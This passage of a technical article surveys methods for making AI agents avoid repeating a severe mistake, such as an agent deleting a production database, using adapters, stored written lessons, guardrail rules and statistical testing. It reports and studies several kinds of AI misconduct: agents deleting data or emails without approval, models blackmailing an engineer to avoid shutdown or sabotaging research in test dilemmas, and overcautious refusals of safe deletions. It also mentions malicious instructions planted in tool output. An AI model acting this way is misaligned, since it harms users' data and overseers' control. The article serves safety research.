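Rehearsal is a simpler method in which the developer keeps old data and mixes it with the new. Kirkpatrick and colleagues note that a network doesn't forget when training alternates between examples of all its tasks, because this adjusts the weights for all of them together. They rejected this for long sequences of tasks because the stored data would grow with the number of tasks.

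For a coding agent, training time and missing data are probably bigger problems than storage. If each new lesson requires training on all earlier ones too, 100 lessons take 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 rounds of practice instead of 100. A company that uses somebody else's model also usually lacks the data that taught the model its skills, so it has to substitute ordinary sessions of its own. Ming and colleagues do retrain their guard on all its earlier lessons, but the guard has only one task to retain.

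The choice of rehearsed sessions also affects overgeneralization. Rehearsing ordinary debugging sessions would preserve debugging ability, but would do little to stop the agent from refusing safe deletions unless some of those sessions included safe deletions.

### One adapter per mistake

Another option is to leave the original weights alone and put the lesson in an adapter. In the common low-rank form, a layer with weight matrix W uses

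W + BA

instead, where A and B are thin matrices. If W is 5,000 by 5,000, it holds 25 million numbers. With a rank of 16, A and B together hold 160,000. B starts at zero, so an untrained adapter has no effect, and removing a trained adapter restores the original model exactly.

*Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, by researchers at Princeton University and Meta, builds a method called Self-Direction on this property. The main experiments used Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights. For each task, the method works as follows:

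1. The unchanged base model attempts the task, and a grader checks the result.
2. If the attempt failed, the method gives it one of five labels: too many steps, too many tool calls, no final response, wrong answer, or an execution error. The model does not see the right answer.
3. The model reviews its own failed run and writes between 8 and 24 short examples of what to do instead.
4. Training on these examples produces a new adapter. Depending on the label, it changes either the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text, or the layers that process each position separately.
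5. The model tries again with the adapter. If that fails too, it makes a last attempt without the adapter, with a note that an earlier attempt failed.
6. The adapter goes into a library, along with a description of the task. When a later attempt fails, a router compares the new task's description with the stored ones and can load the most similar adapter instead of training another.

Making an adapter took about eight minutes on one high-end graphics processor, most of it for reflecting and writing examples. Each adapter takes up about 85 megabytes, and the number of weights trained is at most 0.02 percent of the number in the base model. The same researchers estimate that the examples from 101 failures would not fit into the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

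### How much Self-Direction repaired

On GAIA, a set of 165 research tasks that require web searches, files and calculations, the success rate rose from 38.8 to 55.8 percent. The agent solved 28 more tasks, 21 with an adapter and seven in the last attempt without one. The score could not have fallen, because the method is used only after the grader has rejected an answer.

The fair comparison is with an agent that retries. Giving the unchanged model three independent attempts, and counting a task as solved if any of them succeeded, raised the success rate by 10.9 points, compared with 17 for Self-Direction. Self-Direction used 2.1 attempts per task on average, and the unchanged model needed six to reach the same score. The adapters also scored 10.3 points higher than the same kind of reflection placed in the prompt.

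The content of the adapter matters. This is how often different versions solved GAIA tasks that the base model had just failed:

| Version | Failures recovered |
|---|---|
| Self-Direction | 27.7% |
| Adapters that start from random values | 22.2% |
| One shared adapter for all failures, rank 16 | 16.7% |
| One shared adapter for all failures, rank 64 | 14.6% |
| The least similar adapter in the library | 9.6% |

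A mismatched adapter did worse than a retry with no adapter. Shared adapters, trained on lessons from many failures together as in rehearsal, recovered far fewer tasks than separate ones. Making the shared adapter larger did not help, so limited capacity was probably not the reason.

On Claw-Eval, where agents work with simulated email, calendars and business services, the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 51.6 to 64.6 percent. Each run repeated the whole process independently, including any new reflection and retries, so the result shows that the process is reliable, but not that agents keep avoiding a mistake once the lesson is stored.

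The test with repeated encounters is more informative. Self-Direction repaired only 52 of the 185 mistakes at the first encounter, and two thirds of those repairs lasted through the third. As a result, 81 percent of the mistakes led to a failure in at least one of the three encounters. Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, is the closest of the three benchmarks to the PocketOS agent's work. On it, Self-Direction avoided seven of 44 mistakes in all three encounters, and plain retrying avoided six.

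Lessons also carried over to new tasks. Adapters trained on the easiest GAIA tasks raised success on 86 harder ones from 40.7 to 51.2 percent. A library limited to three adapters raised success on the full set by 16.3 points, nearly as much as training a new adapter for every failure. Reusing adapters is efficient, but these results suggest that much of what the model learns from them is general working habits, such as checking an answer before submitting it. A warning about one kind of deletion would help less on other tasks.

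### A severe mistake in the same system

Self-Direction treats all failures alike. Its five labels describe how an attempt failed, not how much harm it did. A deleted production database and a wrong date in a calendar would both count as a wrong answer and lead to the same amount of training.

A bigger problem is that every task goes to the unchanged base model first, and the router looks for an adapter only after that attempt fails. For a routine error, this takes some extra time. If the PocketOS agent met the same situation again, the base model could delete the database a second time before the router loaded an adapter trained on the first deletion.

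This order also helps the method preserve existing skills. If a developer loaded the adapter before the first attempt, every mistake by the router would affect tasks that the base model already handles well. In the researchers' tests, the router never chose an adapter from another benchmark when the similarity threshold was 0.55, on a scale where an identical task scores 1. Success also held up with thresholds down to about 0.3. But web research and command-line work are easy to tell apart. "Delete the old test volume" and "delete the old customer volume" are much more alike, though only the request to delete customer data needs the warning.

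The router would probably have missed the PocketOS case for the opposite reason. It compares task descriptions, and a routine request for work in staging wouldn't mention deleting a production volume. A router for severe mistakes would have to keep checking as the agent works.

The adapter is also limited by how accurately the model diagnoses its own mistake. On benchmarks, grading the next attempt reveals a wrong diagnosis, but after a real deletion, a company would need a simulated copy of the situation to check whether the diagnosis was right.

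Claw-Eval gives a rough indication of how the method handles safety. Average success rose by 4.1 points, from 71.3 to 75.4 percent, on the 65 tasks mainly about safety, and by 12.2 points on the other 96. The safety tasks had less room to improve because they started higher, but the result gives no reason to expect dangerous mistakes to be easier to repair than others.

### Near-copies and reasons

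A developer with more resources could generate thousands of training examples from one failure, as Peng and colleagues did for their guard. Experiments at Anthropic suggest that the most obvious examples for an agent, which show it behaving well in situations nearly identical to the failure, can fix the test case without fixing much else.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied older Claude models that sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They measured the size of the datasets in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

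| Training data | Size | Rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on about 10,000 examples of the right action in nearly the same situation removed only a third of the misbehavior. Adding the reasons for the action removed most of it. The advice dataset worked as well with one twenty-eighth of the data, even though in its examples the user faced the dilemma and the model only discussed it. The misbehavior rate was much higher, at 19 percent, when Kutasov and colleagues left out a step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude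 should behave.

The difference was clearer in a separate automated audit. Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehavior there, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Kutasov and colleagues therefore consider it risky to train on near-copies of a test, because this removes the failures that reveal a problem without fixing most of it. They think it is sensible for narrow faults, such as weakness to one particular jailbreak.

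Whether a deleted database is a narrow fault depends on why the agent deleted it. If the agent didn't know that one interface deletes volumes immediately, a few direct examples might be enough. But if it tends to guess when it should check, the same tendency could still cause harm elsewhere after training on examples about volumes. It would then be better to train on the reasons, such as why an agent should find out who depends on something before destroying it. However, even the efficient dataset contained 3 million tokens of carefully revised text, and the misbehavior was a deliberate choice in a dilemma, so carelessness may respond differently to this training.

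What a model learns from an example also depends on its earlier training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values, then gave them alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend. Two models with identical alignment training could still adopt different values, depending on the documents. Many rules can fit the same failure, and developers could use such documents to influence which one a model adopts. A model trained on documents explaining why production systems need special care might learn the right rule from fewer deletions.

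Other evidence from Anthropic is mixed. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude trained models to correct ten kinds of failure, one at a time, and improved scores on the target benchmarks for all ten without degrading the models' capabilities. But the fixes could still be narrow, because those benchmarks measure the failures being targeted. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

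### When narrow training has broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change much more than the developer intended. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which a small number of adversarial examples removed a chat model's safety training. Harmless examples also weakened it, but less. Anthropic's advice dataset had a welcome effect of this kind, because training on conversations without any tools changed what a model did when it had tools.

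A small dataset can have a broader effect than a large one, so developers can't predict how broad the effect will be from the number of examples alone. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the advice works because it teaches ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. If they are right, a lesson about a deletion, whether good or bad, will spread furthest when it changes something the model uses in many decisions.

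Plaut also measured a broad side effect in agents. The experiments used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks with simulated tools. A language model scores each run from 0 to 3 for safety and separately for helpfulness. Most of the requests are legitimate but carry some risk. In one task, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but doesn't specify the dose. Before safety training, Qwen 2.5 7B made up a dose and entered it into the record, which scored 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After the training, it asked for the dose, which scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

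Asking was clearly right in that case. But across all of Plaut's training setups, changes in safety and helpfulness moved in opposite directions, in a roughly linear relationship (R² = 0.77). No setup produced an agent that was both safe and very helpful, even when the training rewarded both at once. This is discouraging for a company that wants its agent to stop deleting databases and keep doing its job. The training data did include agents that managed both, such as GPT-5.1, which scored at least 2.5 on each. Plaut leaves open whether the cause was the training method, too little data or a real conflict between the goals.

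### Safety training followed by other training

Plaut's main question was whether safety training survives later training for helpfulness. He expected it would not, given the earlier results with chat models. The four open models he chose, with 7 to 14 billion weights, were unsafe from the start and usually acted at the first opportunity. So he first trained them for safety himself, then for helpfulness.

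Both stages used direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of runs on the same task and makes the better run more probable relative to the worse one, while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point. The better run had to score at least 2 points higher, on safety in the safety stage and on helpfulness in the helpfulness stage. Plaut trained adapters on half of the tasks and tested on the other half, with three different splits. He used a different language model to score the tests, to keep the models from merely learning one judge's preferences.

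He measured persistence as

[Safety(S, H) − Safety(H)] / [Safety(S) − Safety(H)],

where S stands for safety training, H for helpfulness training, and "S, H" for one followed by the other. A value of 0 means that helpfulness training erased the safety gains, and 1 means that it left them intact. The average was 0.84 under both of the limits on movement that he tried. Individual models ranged from 0.64 to 1.05. In the reverse order, almost nothing of the earlier helpfulness training survived, with averages of 0.11 and 0.04.

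One possible objection is that the second stage kept the model close to its safe starting point. Plaut replies that the first stage had the same kind of limit and still changed the models far more. He could not rule out that his helpfulness training was ineffective, which would make the effects of any earlier training look lasting. He also acknowledges that he tested only one training method on one benchmark with small models, and that he does not explain the mechanism. He suggests that safety and helpfulness may overlap enough in these tasks that a model trained for safety is already close to being helpful. If so, later training on unrelated work might do more damage to the safety training.

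An average can also hide a relapse on a single task. If the safety score on one of the 72 test tasks fell from 3 to 0, the average would drop by only 0.04. If the average had earlier risen by 1 point, the agent could repeat the same disaster every time it attempted that task and still show 96 percent persistence.

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether improvements from training on documents would last in a small Claude model. They trained versions of it on documents about the constitution, some with further examples of good behavior, and then applied reinforcement learning. The improvements lasted, and these versions stayed ahead of one trained without the documents. However, the reinforcement learning was aimed at harmlessness, so it reinforced behavior close to what the documents had taught. Months of training on coding speed would be a harder test.

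### Supervised and reinforcement updates

The choice of training method probably affects how much an agent forgets. Supervised fine-tuning strengthens a response that somebody has written, while reinforcement learning strengthens those of the model's own responses that earn rewards. Let p be the probability of the safe response and z the raw score from which the network computes it. The push on z is

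1 − p in supervised training, and p(1 − p) on average in reinforcement learning,

if the safe response earns 1 and everything else earns 0. At p = 0.01, the supervised push is 100 times as strong. With GRPO's division by the spread of rewards, it is about 10 times as strong. At p = 0.9, the pushes are nearly equal.

Supervised training can therefore teach an agent a response it almost never gives, which is useful after a single failure, but it makes large changes to weights that other behaviors also depend on. Reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what the model already does some of the time. Each update should disturb other behavior less, but training may take many more updates, and the agent has to face the dangerous situation repeatedly in a simulator.

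This argument covers only the size of the weight change, and the experiments do not show how much each method makes a model forget. Kutasov and colleagues used mostly supervised training because it was faster to work with. They report that the same prompts had similar effects on misbehavior in reinforcement learning, but this comparison did not cover lost skills. Plaut used DPO in both stages, which belongs to neither group because it learns from stored pairs of runs. A direct comparison would use each method to teach an agent the same lesson about the same deletion until the two agents were equally safe, then check which other tasks each could no longer do.

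## Written lessons in an agent's memory

An agent can learn from a failure without changing its model's weights by writing down what went wrong and reading the note before its next attempt. Changing the weights takes training examples, computing time and a way to check the result, while a lesson can be written after a single failure, and people can read and correct it. But a note helps only if its conclusion is right and the agent finds and follows it. Some recent systems therefore require evidence before they rely on a lesson, which can delay the use of a lesson from a disaster that has happened only once.

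### From a failed run to a stored lesson

The method goes back to Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*. A Reflexion agent learns from a failure in four steps:

1. A language model, the actor, attempts a task, and the system records every action and observation.
2. An evaluator scores the attempt, often only as a success or a failure.
3. After a failure, a language model reads the record and writes a short account of what went wrong and what to do instead.
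4. The system stores this text, resets the environment and includes the text in the actor's prompt for the next attempt.

In one example, an agent in a simulated room has to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It finds both on desk 1 and picks up the mug, but then walks to desk 2 and tries to switch on a lamp that isn't there. In its reflection, the agent writes that it should have looked for the lamp first and notes that the lamp is on desk 1. On the second attempt, it goes to desk 1, picks up the mug first again, and succeeds. The agent's explanation of its failure was wrong, but the lesson still worked because it recorded where the lamp was.

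Over 12 trials, Reflexion agents solved 130 of 134 household tasks of this sort, while agents that retried without reflecting stopped improving after six or seven trials. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Reflexion agents reached 91 percent accuracy, compared with 80 percent for GPT-4 alone. Reflection did not help in a simulated online shop, where Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials because the agent wrote no useful reflections. On 50 hard programming problems, an agent that reflected without running any tests scored 52 percent, while one that didn't reflect scored 60 percent. The agent that reflected could not tell whether its program was already correct, so it sometimes made harmful edits.

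Two features of the design suit routine errors better than catastrophic ones. The environment resets after every failure, unlike a production database. The memory also keeps only the last one to three reflections, so three later failures of any kind would push out the lesson from deleting a database. The Reflexion agent in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) still keeps at most three lessons and discards the oldest first.

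### How an agent loses a lesson it has written

Some agents rewrite their whole memory as they work. *AMBER* (2026) compares such an agent with one that only adds to its memory. After a website first rejected an invalid action, the agent that rewrote its memory repeated that action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for the agent that only added to it. The first agent repeated the action six or more times in 15.4 percent of cases, and the second did so in 3.3 percent.

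Long sessions cause a similar loss, because a system has to summarize the conversation when it no longer fits into the model's context window. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) tested this with an agent that reviewed an email inbox and suggested deletions. The user had told it not to act until they said so. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before the summary. Afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the user's instruction. A lesson about databases could be lost from a conversation in the same way, so it is safer to store it separately and reinsert it after every summary.

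An agent with a large memory can't read every lesson before every task, so it usually looks up the few that most resemble the current situation. A search based on the task description would probably have missed the PocketOS case, as would the Self-Direction router. In *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026), each lesson has a cue that names a phase of the work and an observable trigger. A cue such as "tool selection: a credential that the task did not supply" could match when the agent finds the token, if the system checks cues throughout the session.

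Even a lesson in the prompt can lose its effect. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) gave models eight rules for a long debugging session, three requirements and five prohibitions. Compliance with the prohibitions fell as the conversation grew, but compliance with the requirements did not. By the thirteenth turn, Mistral Large 3 still included a required incident number in every response, but 63 percent of those responses broke a ban on bullet points. It may therefore be better to write "before any deletion, name the volume and ask the user to confirm" than "never delete production data", though a model may treat a ban on deletion differently from a ban on bullet points.

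*SEAGym* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2026), which presents an environment for testing agents that revise their own instructions and tools, describes a failure closer to the PocketOS case. One agent had a stored lesson to list every constraint in a task and verify each one, but it still ran a program that the task forbade. Nothing in the system enforced the lesson. Some lessons may also work better in weights than in text. In the Self-Direction experiments, adapters did better than the same kind of reflection in the prompt.

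### When the lesson is wrong

An agent that misunderstands why it failed can save the wrong lesson to memory. *LongPuzzleBench* (2026) gave agents visual puzzles in which an early choice can make the level unsolvable. None of 126 retries solved the level, with or without memory, and 79 percent ended in exactly the same dead end as before. In all 24 of their summaries, the agents blamed the execution or something they had failed to see, such as a click that did not register. They never identified the real cause, that the free spaces had run out, and in 15 summaries they advised resuming the failed attempt. An agent that deleted a database while fixing a credential mismatch could likewise write a lesson about credentials and leave out the deletion.

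A written lesson can also preserve a mistake. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), robots stored recipes from earlier attempts, and in 41 of 93 later failures they repeated movements to stored coordinates. *StateWise* (2026) changed one memory record in each of 150 cases and found that a wrong record could lead an agent to unsafe actions. Deleting the record reduced the harm, but the agent then lacked information it needed to finish the task.

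Overly broad wording is harder to notice, because the lesson does prevent the original failure. To weigh the benefit of a lesson u against the damage, Tang and colleagues use two measures:

near-transfer gain = Δ_near(u), and boundary harm = max(0, −Δ_boundary(u)),

where Δ is the average change in score and the boundary cases are the look-alikes. Suppose "never delete" raises an agent's score from 0.6 to 0.8 on dangerous deletions and lowers it from 0.9 to 0.5 on safe ones. The gain is 0.2 and the harm is 0.4. Tang and colleagues also had agents store one lesson after another. Errors accumulated, especially when the agents kept every lesson that improved the episode it came from. Adding an explicit condition to a harmful lesson often removed much of the harm and kept the benefit.

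### Testing a lesson before keeping it

Their method, Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution (FGSE), treats each lesson as a hypothesis and tries to refute it. A language model writes the lesson in four fields: a precondition for when it applies, a change in behavior, an expected effect, and a verifier, which is a program or other external check that can score the result. The system adds the lesson temporarily and runs the agent with and without it on three sets of test cases, or probes:

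- **Target-transfer probes** (8 by default) are tasks where the lesson should help but that look different from the original.
- **Falsification probes** (16) try to expose overgeneralization. They include cases at the edge of the precondition, cases just outside it, and decoys that look similar but need different behavior.
- **Regression probes** (16) are tasks that the agent already solves.

The lesson enters permanent memory only if the average gain on the target-transfer probes is at least 0.03, the failure rate on the falsification probes is at most 5 percent, and the average loss on the regression probes is at most 0.01. If the lesson doesn't meet all three thresholds, but the gain is large enough and a narrower precondition would separate the failures from the successes, the system rewrites the precondition once and tests again. Otherwise it rejects the lesson.

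One candidate rule, from a calendar task, told the agent to edit the existing event instead of creating a new one whenever a user mentioned "reschedule". The gain was 10.4 percent, but the rule failed 3 of the 16 falsification probes because it also applied when users wanted a second event or a changed reminder. A narrower version required exactly one matching event and an explicit request to change its time. It gained 7.6 percent and failed no probes, so the system kept it. Another candidate told the agent to follow urgent instructions in the output of its tools. This saved time on some tasks, but it failed 5 of 16 probes, some of which contained malicious instructions. The system rejected it because no clear condition separated the cases where the rule helped from those where it did harm.

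The results compare as follows:

| System | Failures on falsification probes | Regression damage | Stored lessons that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSE | 5.0% | 1.3% | 3.6% |
| ACE, which keeps a growing playbook | 11.6% | 3.3% | 7.9% |
| A-Mem, which links and reorganizes notes | 13.2% | 3.8% | 8.7% |
| FGSE with a language model's opinion instead of the verifier | 13.8% | 3.9% | 9.4% |
| FGSE without falsification probes | 18.6% | 4.1% | 10.6% |

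FGSE achieved this while still learning useful lessons. On AppWorld, a set of tasks with simulated phone and web apps, it completed 78.8 percent of goals, compared with 68.2 percent for ACE with the same language model. A-Mem ran on a smaller model, but FGSE's rate of harmful lessons on that model was 4.5 percent, still only about half of A-Mem's. The comparison includes no results for Reflexion. The last two rows are the most useful for a company adopting the method, because they show that much of the safety comes from hard test cases and from checks that don't rely on a model's judgment.

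A single failure in 16 probes blocks a lesson, because 6.25 percent is above the 5 percent limit. But a lesson with a true failure rate of 17 percent would still pass all 16 about one time in 20. A developer would need 59 clean probes to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 5 percent. Tang and colleagues prove guarantees for a stricter gate that uses confidence bounds, but these guarantees hold only for cases like those the probe generator produces.

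### The deleted-database lesson at the gate

Suppose the PocketOS agent's first lesson is "never delete". With this lesson, the agent should do well on the target-transfer probes but fail on safe deletions, such as removing test junk at a user's request. A refined lesson might apply only when the deletion is irreversible and the agent has not confirmed what depends on the volume. It would require the agent to check and ask the user. The verifier could inspect a simulated database after each run. The test would also need a simulated user to answer questions, because otherwise the task would count as unfinished whenever the agent asked a justified question.

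Requiring a minimum gain causes a problem specific to rare mistakes. If the agent deletes the wrong database in only one attempt out of 100, even a perfect lesson raises the average score by at most 0.01, which is below the required 0.03. With eight probes and one attempt at each, the agent has a 92 percent chance of making no mistake even without the lesson. The measured gain is then zero, and the gate rejects a lesson that would have prevented every such deletion.

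A developer can avoid this by starting the probes at the moment the agent has found the powerful token and is about to fix the mismatch. If the agent deletes the volume in half of those probes, a good lesson could gain up to 0.5. But the gate's formula doesn't include severity. A later analysis by Tang and colleagues does include a harm weight, but that weight measures the damage that bad lessons do, not the damage that a good lesson prevents.

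Passing the gate also doesn't make the mistake impossible. When a lesson applies, FGSE describes the new policy as a mixture,

π_new = 0.2 · π_old + 0.8 · π_lesson.

If the old policy deletes the volume with a probability of 0.6 and the lesson's policy never does, a mixture that gives the old policy a weight of 0.2 still deletes it with a probability of 0.12. This is not a forecast, because in practice the lesson changes the prompt or the tool settings. But the formula shows that a lesson can leave some chance of deletion, while an exact table of forbidden actions reduces it to zero.

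### Trust that grows with the number of reports

FGSE needs a simulator and a verifier. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting with neither, where a guardrail learns only from users' occasional reports that it decided wrongly. The guardrail is a language model that allows or refuses each action. At the end of each day, a stronger language model turns the new reports into at most three broad rules, such as a rule that people in confidential jobs may share public information.

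A broad rule can cover cases that need different labels, so LiSA also writes local rules wherever similar cases have received different labels. In one example, telling others that a friend attended a lecture was acceptable if the lecture was a public talk but not if it was a meeting of a fringe group. The system then gives the guardrail both rules, along with the features that distinguish the cases.

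For every broad rule, LiSA counts the supporting reports s and the contradicting reports c. Let θ be the probability that the rule gives the right answer in the next case where it comes up. If all values of θ are equally likely at the start, the reports lead to the distribution

θ ~ Beta(1 + s, 1 + c).

LiSA does not use the average of this distribution. It uses a low quantile, a value that θ exceeds with high probability. When no report contradicts the rule, the δ-quantile is δ^(1/(s+1)), which gives:

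| Supporting reports, with none against | 10% quantile | 5% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.224 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.473 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.549 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.607 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.762 |

When all reports are clean, LiSA gives a rule with ten reports a much higher confidence value than a rule with one. In the experiments, this value was the 5 percent quantile, and LiSA showed a broad rule to the guardrail only if the value was at least 0.55. A broad rule with only clean reports needed five of them, because four left it just below the threshold.

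Kim and colleagues simulated five to ten days of use on two privacy benchmarks, PrivacyLens+ and ConFaide+, and on AgentHarm, which tests for harmful actions by agents. LiSA did best on all three and with two different language models as the guardrail. The table gives the F1 score on new cases after the last day, averaged over the benchmarks and over both labels, for the Gemini guardrail:

| Method | Correct reports | 20% of reports wrong |
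|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Retrieval of similar past cases | 0.891 | 0.863 |
| Broad rules only | 0.936 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.917 |

When reports are correct, most of LiSA's advantage comes from local rules, and the score falls to 0.931 without them. The evidence requirement makes almost no difference to the average in that case, but when a fifth of the reports are wrong, removing it lowers the score from 0.917 to 0.854. Without the requirement, a single mistaken report can become a rule that distorts many later decisions.

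### One report of a disaster

The same requirement hurts a company that has just lost a database. A single report of the loss gives the new rule a score of 0.224, so LiSA stores the rule but does not show it to the guardrail. If no other rule applies, the guardrail decides as it did before the disaster. A hidden rule is never used, so it gains support mainly when later reports lead to similar rules. In the simulation, users report only the guardrail's mistakes, so the guardrail might have to wrongly approve four more deletions before LiSA shows it the rule, although some of those could be harmless near misses.

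The delay is less predictable because a new rule's score depends on what else users reported that day. LiSA turns all of a day's reports into rules together, and each new rule receives support from every report with the same correct label, whatever its subject. If the deletion is reported on the same day as five unrelated actions that the guardrail should have refused, the deletion rule starts with six supports, scores 0.65 and takes effect immediately. If it is reported on the same day as five complaints about needless refusals, the rule starts with one support and five contradictions and scores about 0.05.

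Local rules might avoid the delay, because LiSA shows them without requiring a minimum amount of evidence. LiSA creates local rules only from a group of similar cases that contains both labels, so a developer could pair the dangerous deletion with a safe case that looks like it, such as deleting an empty test volume at the user's request. If LiSA grouped the two, both rules would be available from the next day. Kim and colleagues did not test this.

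### Separate thresholds for refusing and allowing

LiSA allows separate thresholds for rules that recommend refusal and rules that recommend permission. If a company lowered the refusal threshold to 0.2, one report would be enough to activate the deletion rule. But the lower threshold would also apply to every other refusal rule, including one based on a user's mistaken complaint about a shared calendar, because the threshold depends on the recommended decision, not on how much harm the rule prevents. Kim and colleagues advise developers to consider how bad a wrong refusal would be compared with a wrong permission, but they kept both thresholds at 0.55 and do not claim to have shown that separate values control the balance between these errors. Their simulations were a poor test of this, because the surviving rules soon had high scores anyway.

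Setting each rule's threshold by severity would suit catastrophic mistakes better. As a starting point, Elkan's formula puts the threshold at about 0.001 when a missed danger is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. But a rule with no reports scores 0.05 at the 5 percent quantile, so even that rule would pass, and the requirement would no longer filter anything out.

The difficulty comes from using one number for both doubt about whether the report is true and doubt about whether the rule applies to other cases. After a database is deleted, an investigation can confirm what happened, which leaves little doubt about the report. Whether the rule applies to other cases is still as uncertain as it would be after any other single example. A confirmed disaster could therefore justify not waiting for more reports, but it does not justify skipping the tests on cases that look similar.

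None of the memory systems described here adjusts how much evidence a lesson needs according to the severity of the mistake. In *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens*, each lesson has a confidence level based on how clearly the episode supports it, but no field for the amount of harm. In *SearchOS-V1* (2026), a team of agents shares a record of failed searches, and the "do not retry" advice gets stronger each time a failure recurs. This is sensible for fruitless searches, but it weights errors by frequency, as an ordinary training loss does.

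### What happens when a few failures drive the changes

SEAGym offers some evidence on the opposite risk, that of acting on too few examples. Zheng and colleagues tested a method called AHE, in which an agent rewrites its own prompts, memory, tools and supporting software after each batch of tasks. They kept the 80 training tasks the same and varied the number of tasks per batch. The table shows the success rate on 55 new tasks of the same kind:

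| Tasks per batch | Number of updates | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 38.2% | 23.6% |
| 20 | 20 | 40.0% | 49.1% |
| 40 | 10 | 41.8% | 43.6% |
| 80 | 5 | 41.8% | 25.5% |

In one batch of ten tasks, nine crashed for technical reasons, so the agent had only one genuine failure to learn from, in which it kept rewriting the same file while working on a chess problem. The update generalized from this one case, adding warnings against repeated rewrites and repeated failed commands. This looks like the expected overgeneralization, but the low final score came instead from a later update, which left a setting that the software did not accept, so none of the last ten tasks could start. Since the largest batches also did badly, the table is better evidence that frequent or sweeping changes can break an agent than that small samples teach the wrong lessons.

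One lesson from the run with batches of 20 did last. The agent had failed a programming task because it left an extra compiled file in the output folder, and the update added a rule to clean up before submitting. The next saved version solved that task, and so did the final one. In the version between them, a software fault caused errors in 66 of the 80 tasks, including this one. An agent can also lose skills without any change to its weights. In the same run, the final version solved 13 training tasks that the original had failed, but failed 4 that the original had solved.

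After an agent deletes one database, a company could block the deletion call immediately and test a narrower lesson on several dozen dangerous and safe deletions in a simulator. It would replace the block with the lesson only if the lesson passed. These tests would produce the evidence that LiSA waits for without any further loss of data. Their usefulness would still depend on how well the simulated cases represent the situations in which the agent will next find a key it should not use.

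## Testing whether the avoidance lasts and stays within bounds

After a lesson about a deleted database, an agent may go months without deleting another, but the mistake was rare to begin with, so the same might have happened without the lesson. To tell whether the lesson worked, developers need either a very large number of tests or tests that concentrate on situations where the agent is likely to fail. They also have to measure how often the lesson makes the agent refuse needlessly and how much it weakens the agent's other skills.

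### What a clean record proves

If an agent makes a severe mistake with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, it gets through n trials without a mistake with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95 percent confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if an agent completes n trials without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication in a series of more than 30 patients. For agents, 300 trials without a failure support a rate below 1 percent, and supporting a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials, or 5,000 hours of agent time at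 ten minutes per trial. If one trial fails, supporting that lower rate takes about 47,000 trials.

Good agents often fail such a test. An agent that deletes a database once in 30,000 sessions on average does so at a third of the target rate of 1 in 10,000, but it has only a 37 percent chance of completing 30,000 sessions without a deletion. To pass 95 percent of the time, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 585,000.

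A developer may only want to know whether a lesson has halved the rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares how probable a clean record is under a high rate p₁ and a low rate p₀:

[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ.

If an improvement halves the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, a clean record on 520 prompts is still 0.77 times as likely without the improvement as with it. Lowering that ratio to 0.1 takes 458 prompts if the rate is halved from 1 percent, but about 46,000 if it is halved from 1 in 10,000. In the second case, a single failure among 520 prompts is about 26 times as much evidence against the improvement, measured in bits, as a clean record is for it.

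These figures all assume independent trials, but runs in a simulator often share a cause. Suppose an agent deletes databases only at companies that leave an account-wide token in a project file. Then 30,000 runs in a simulated company without such a file provide no evidence about the danger. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical example in which one hidden factor decides every attempt. Two steps that each have a 1 percent chance of success then both succeed 1 percent of the time, rather than the 0.01 percent expected if they were independent.

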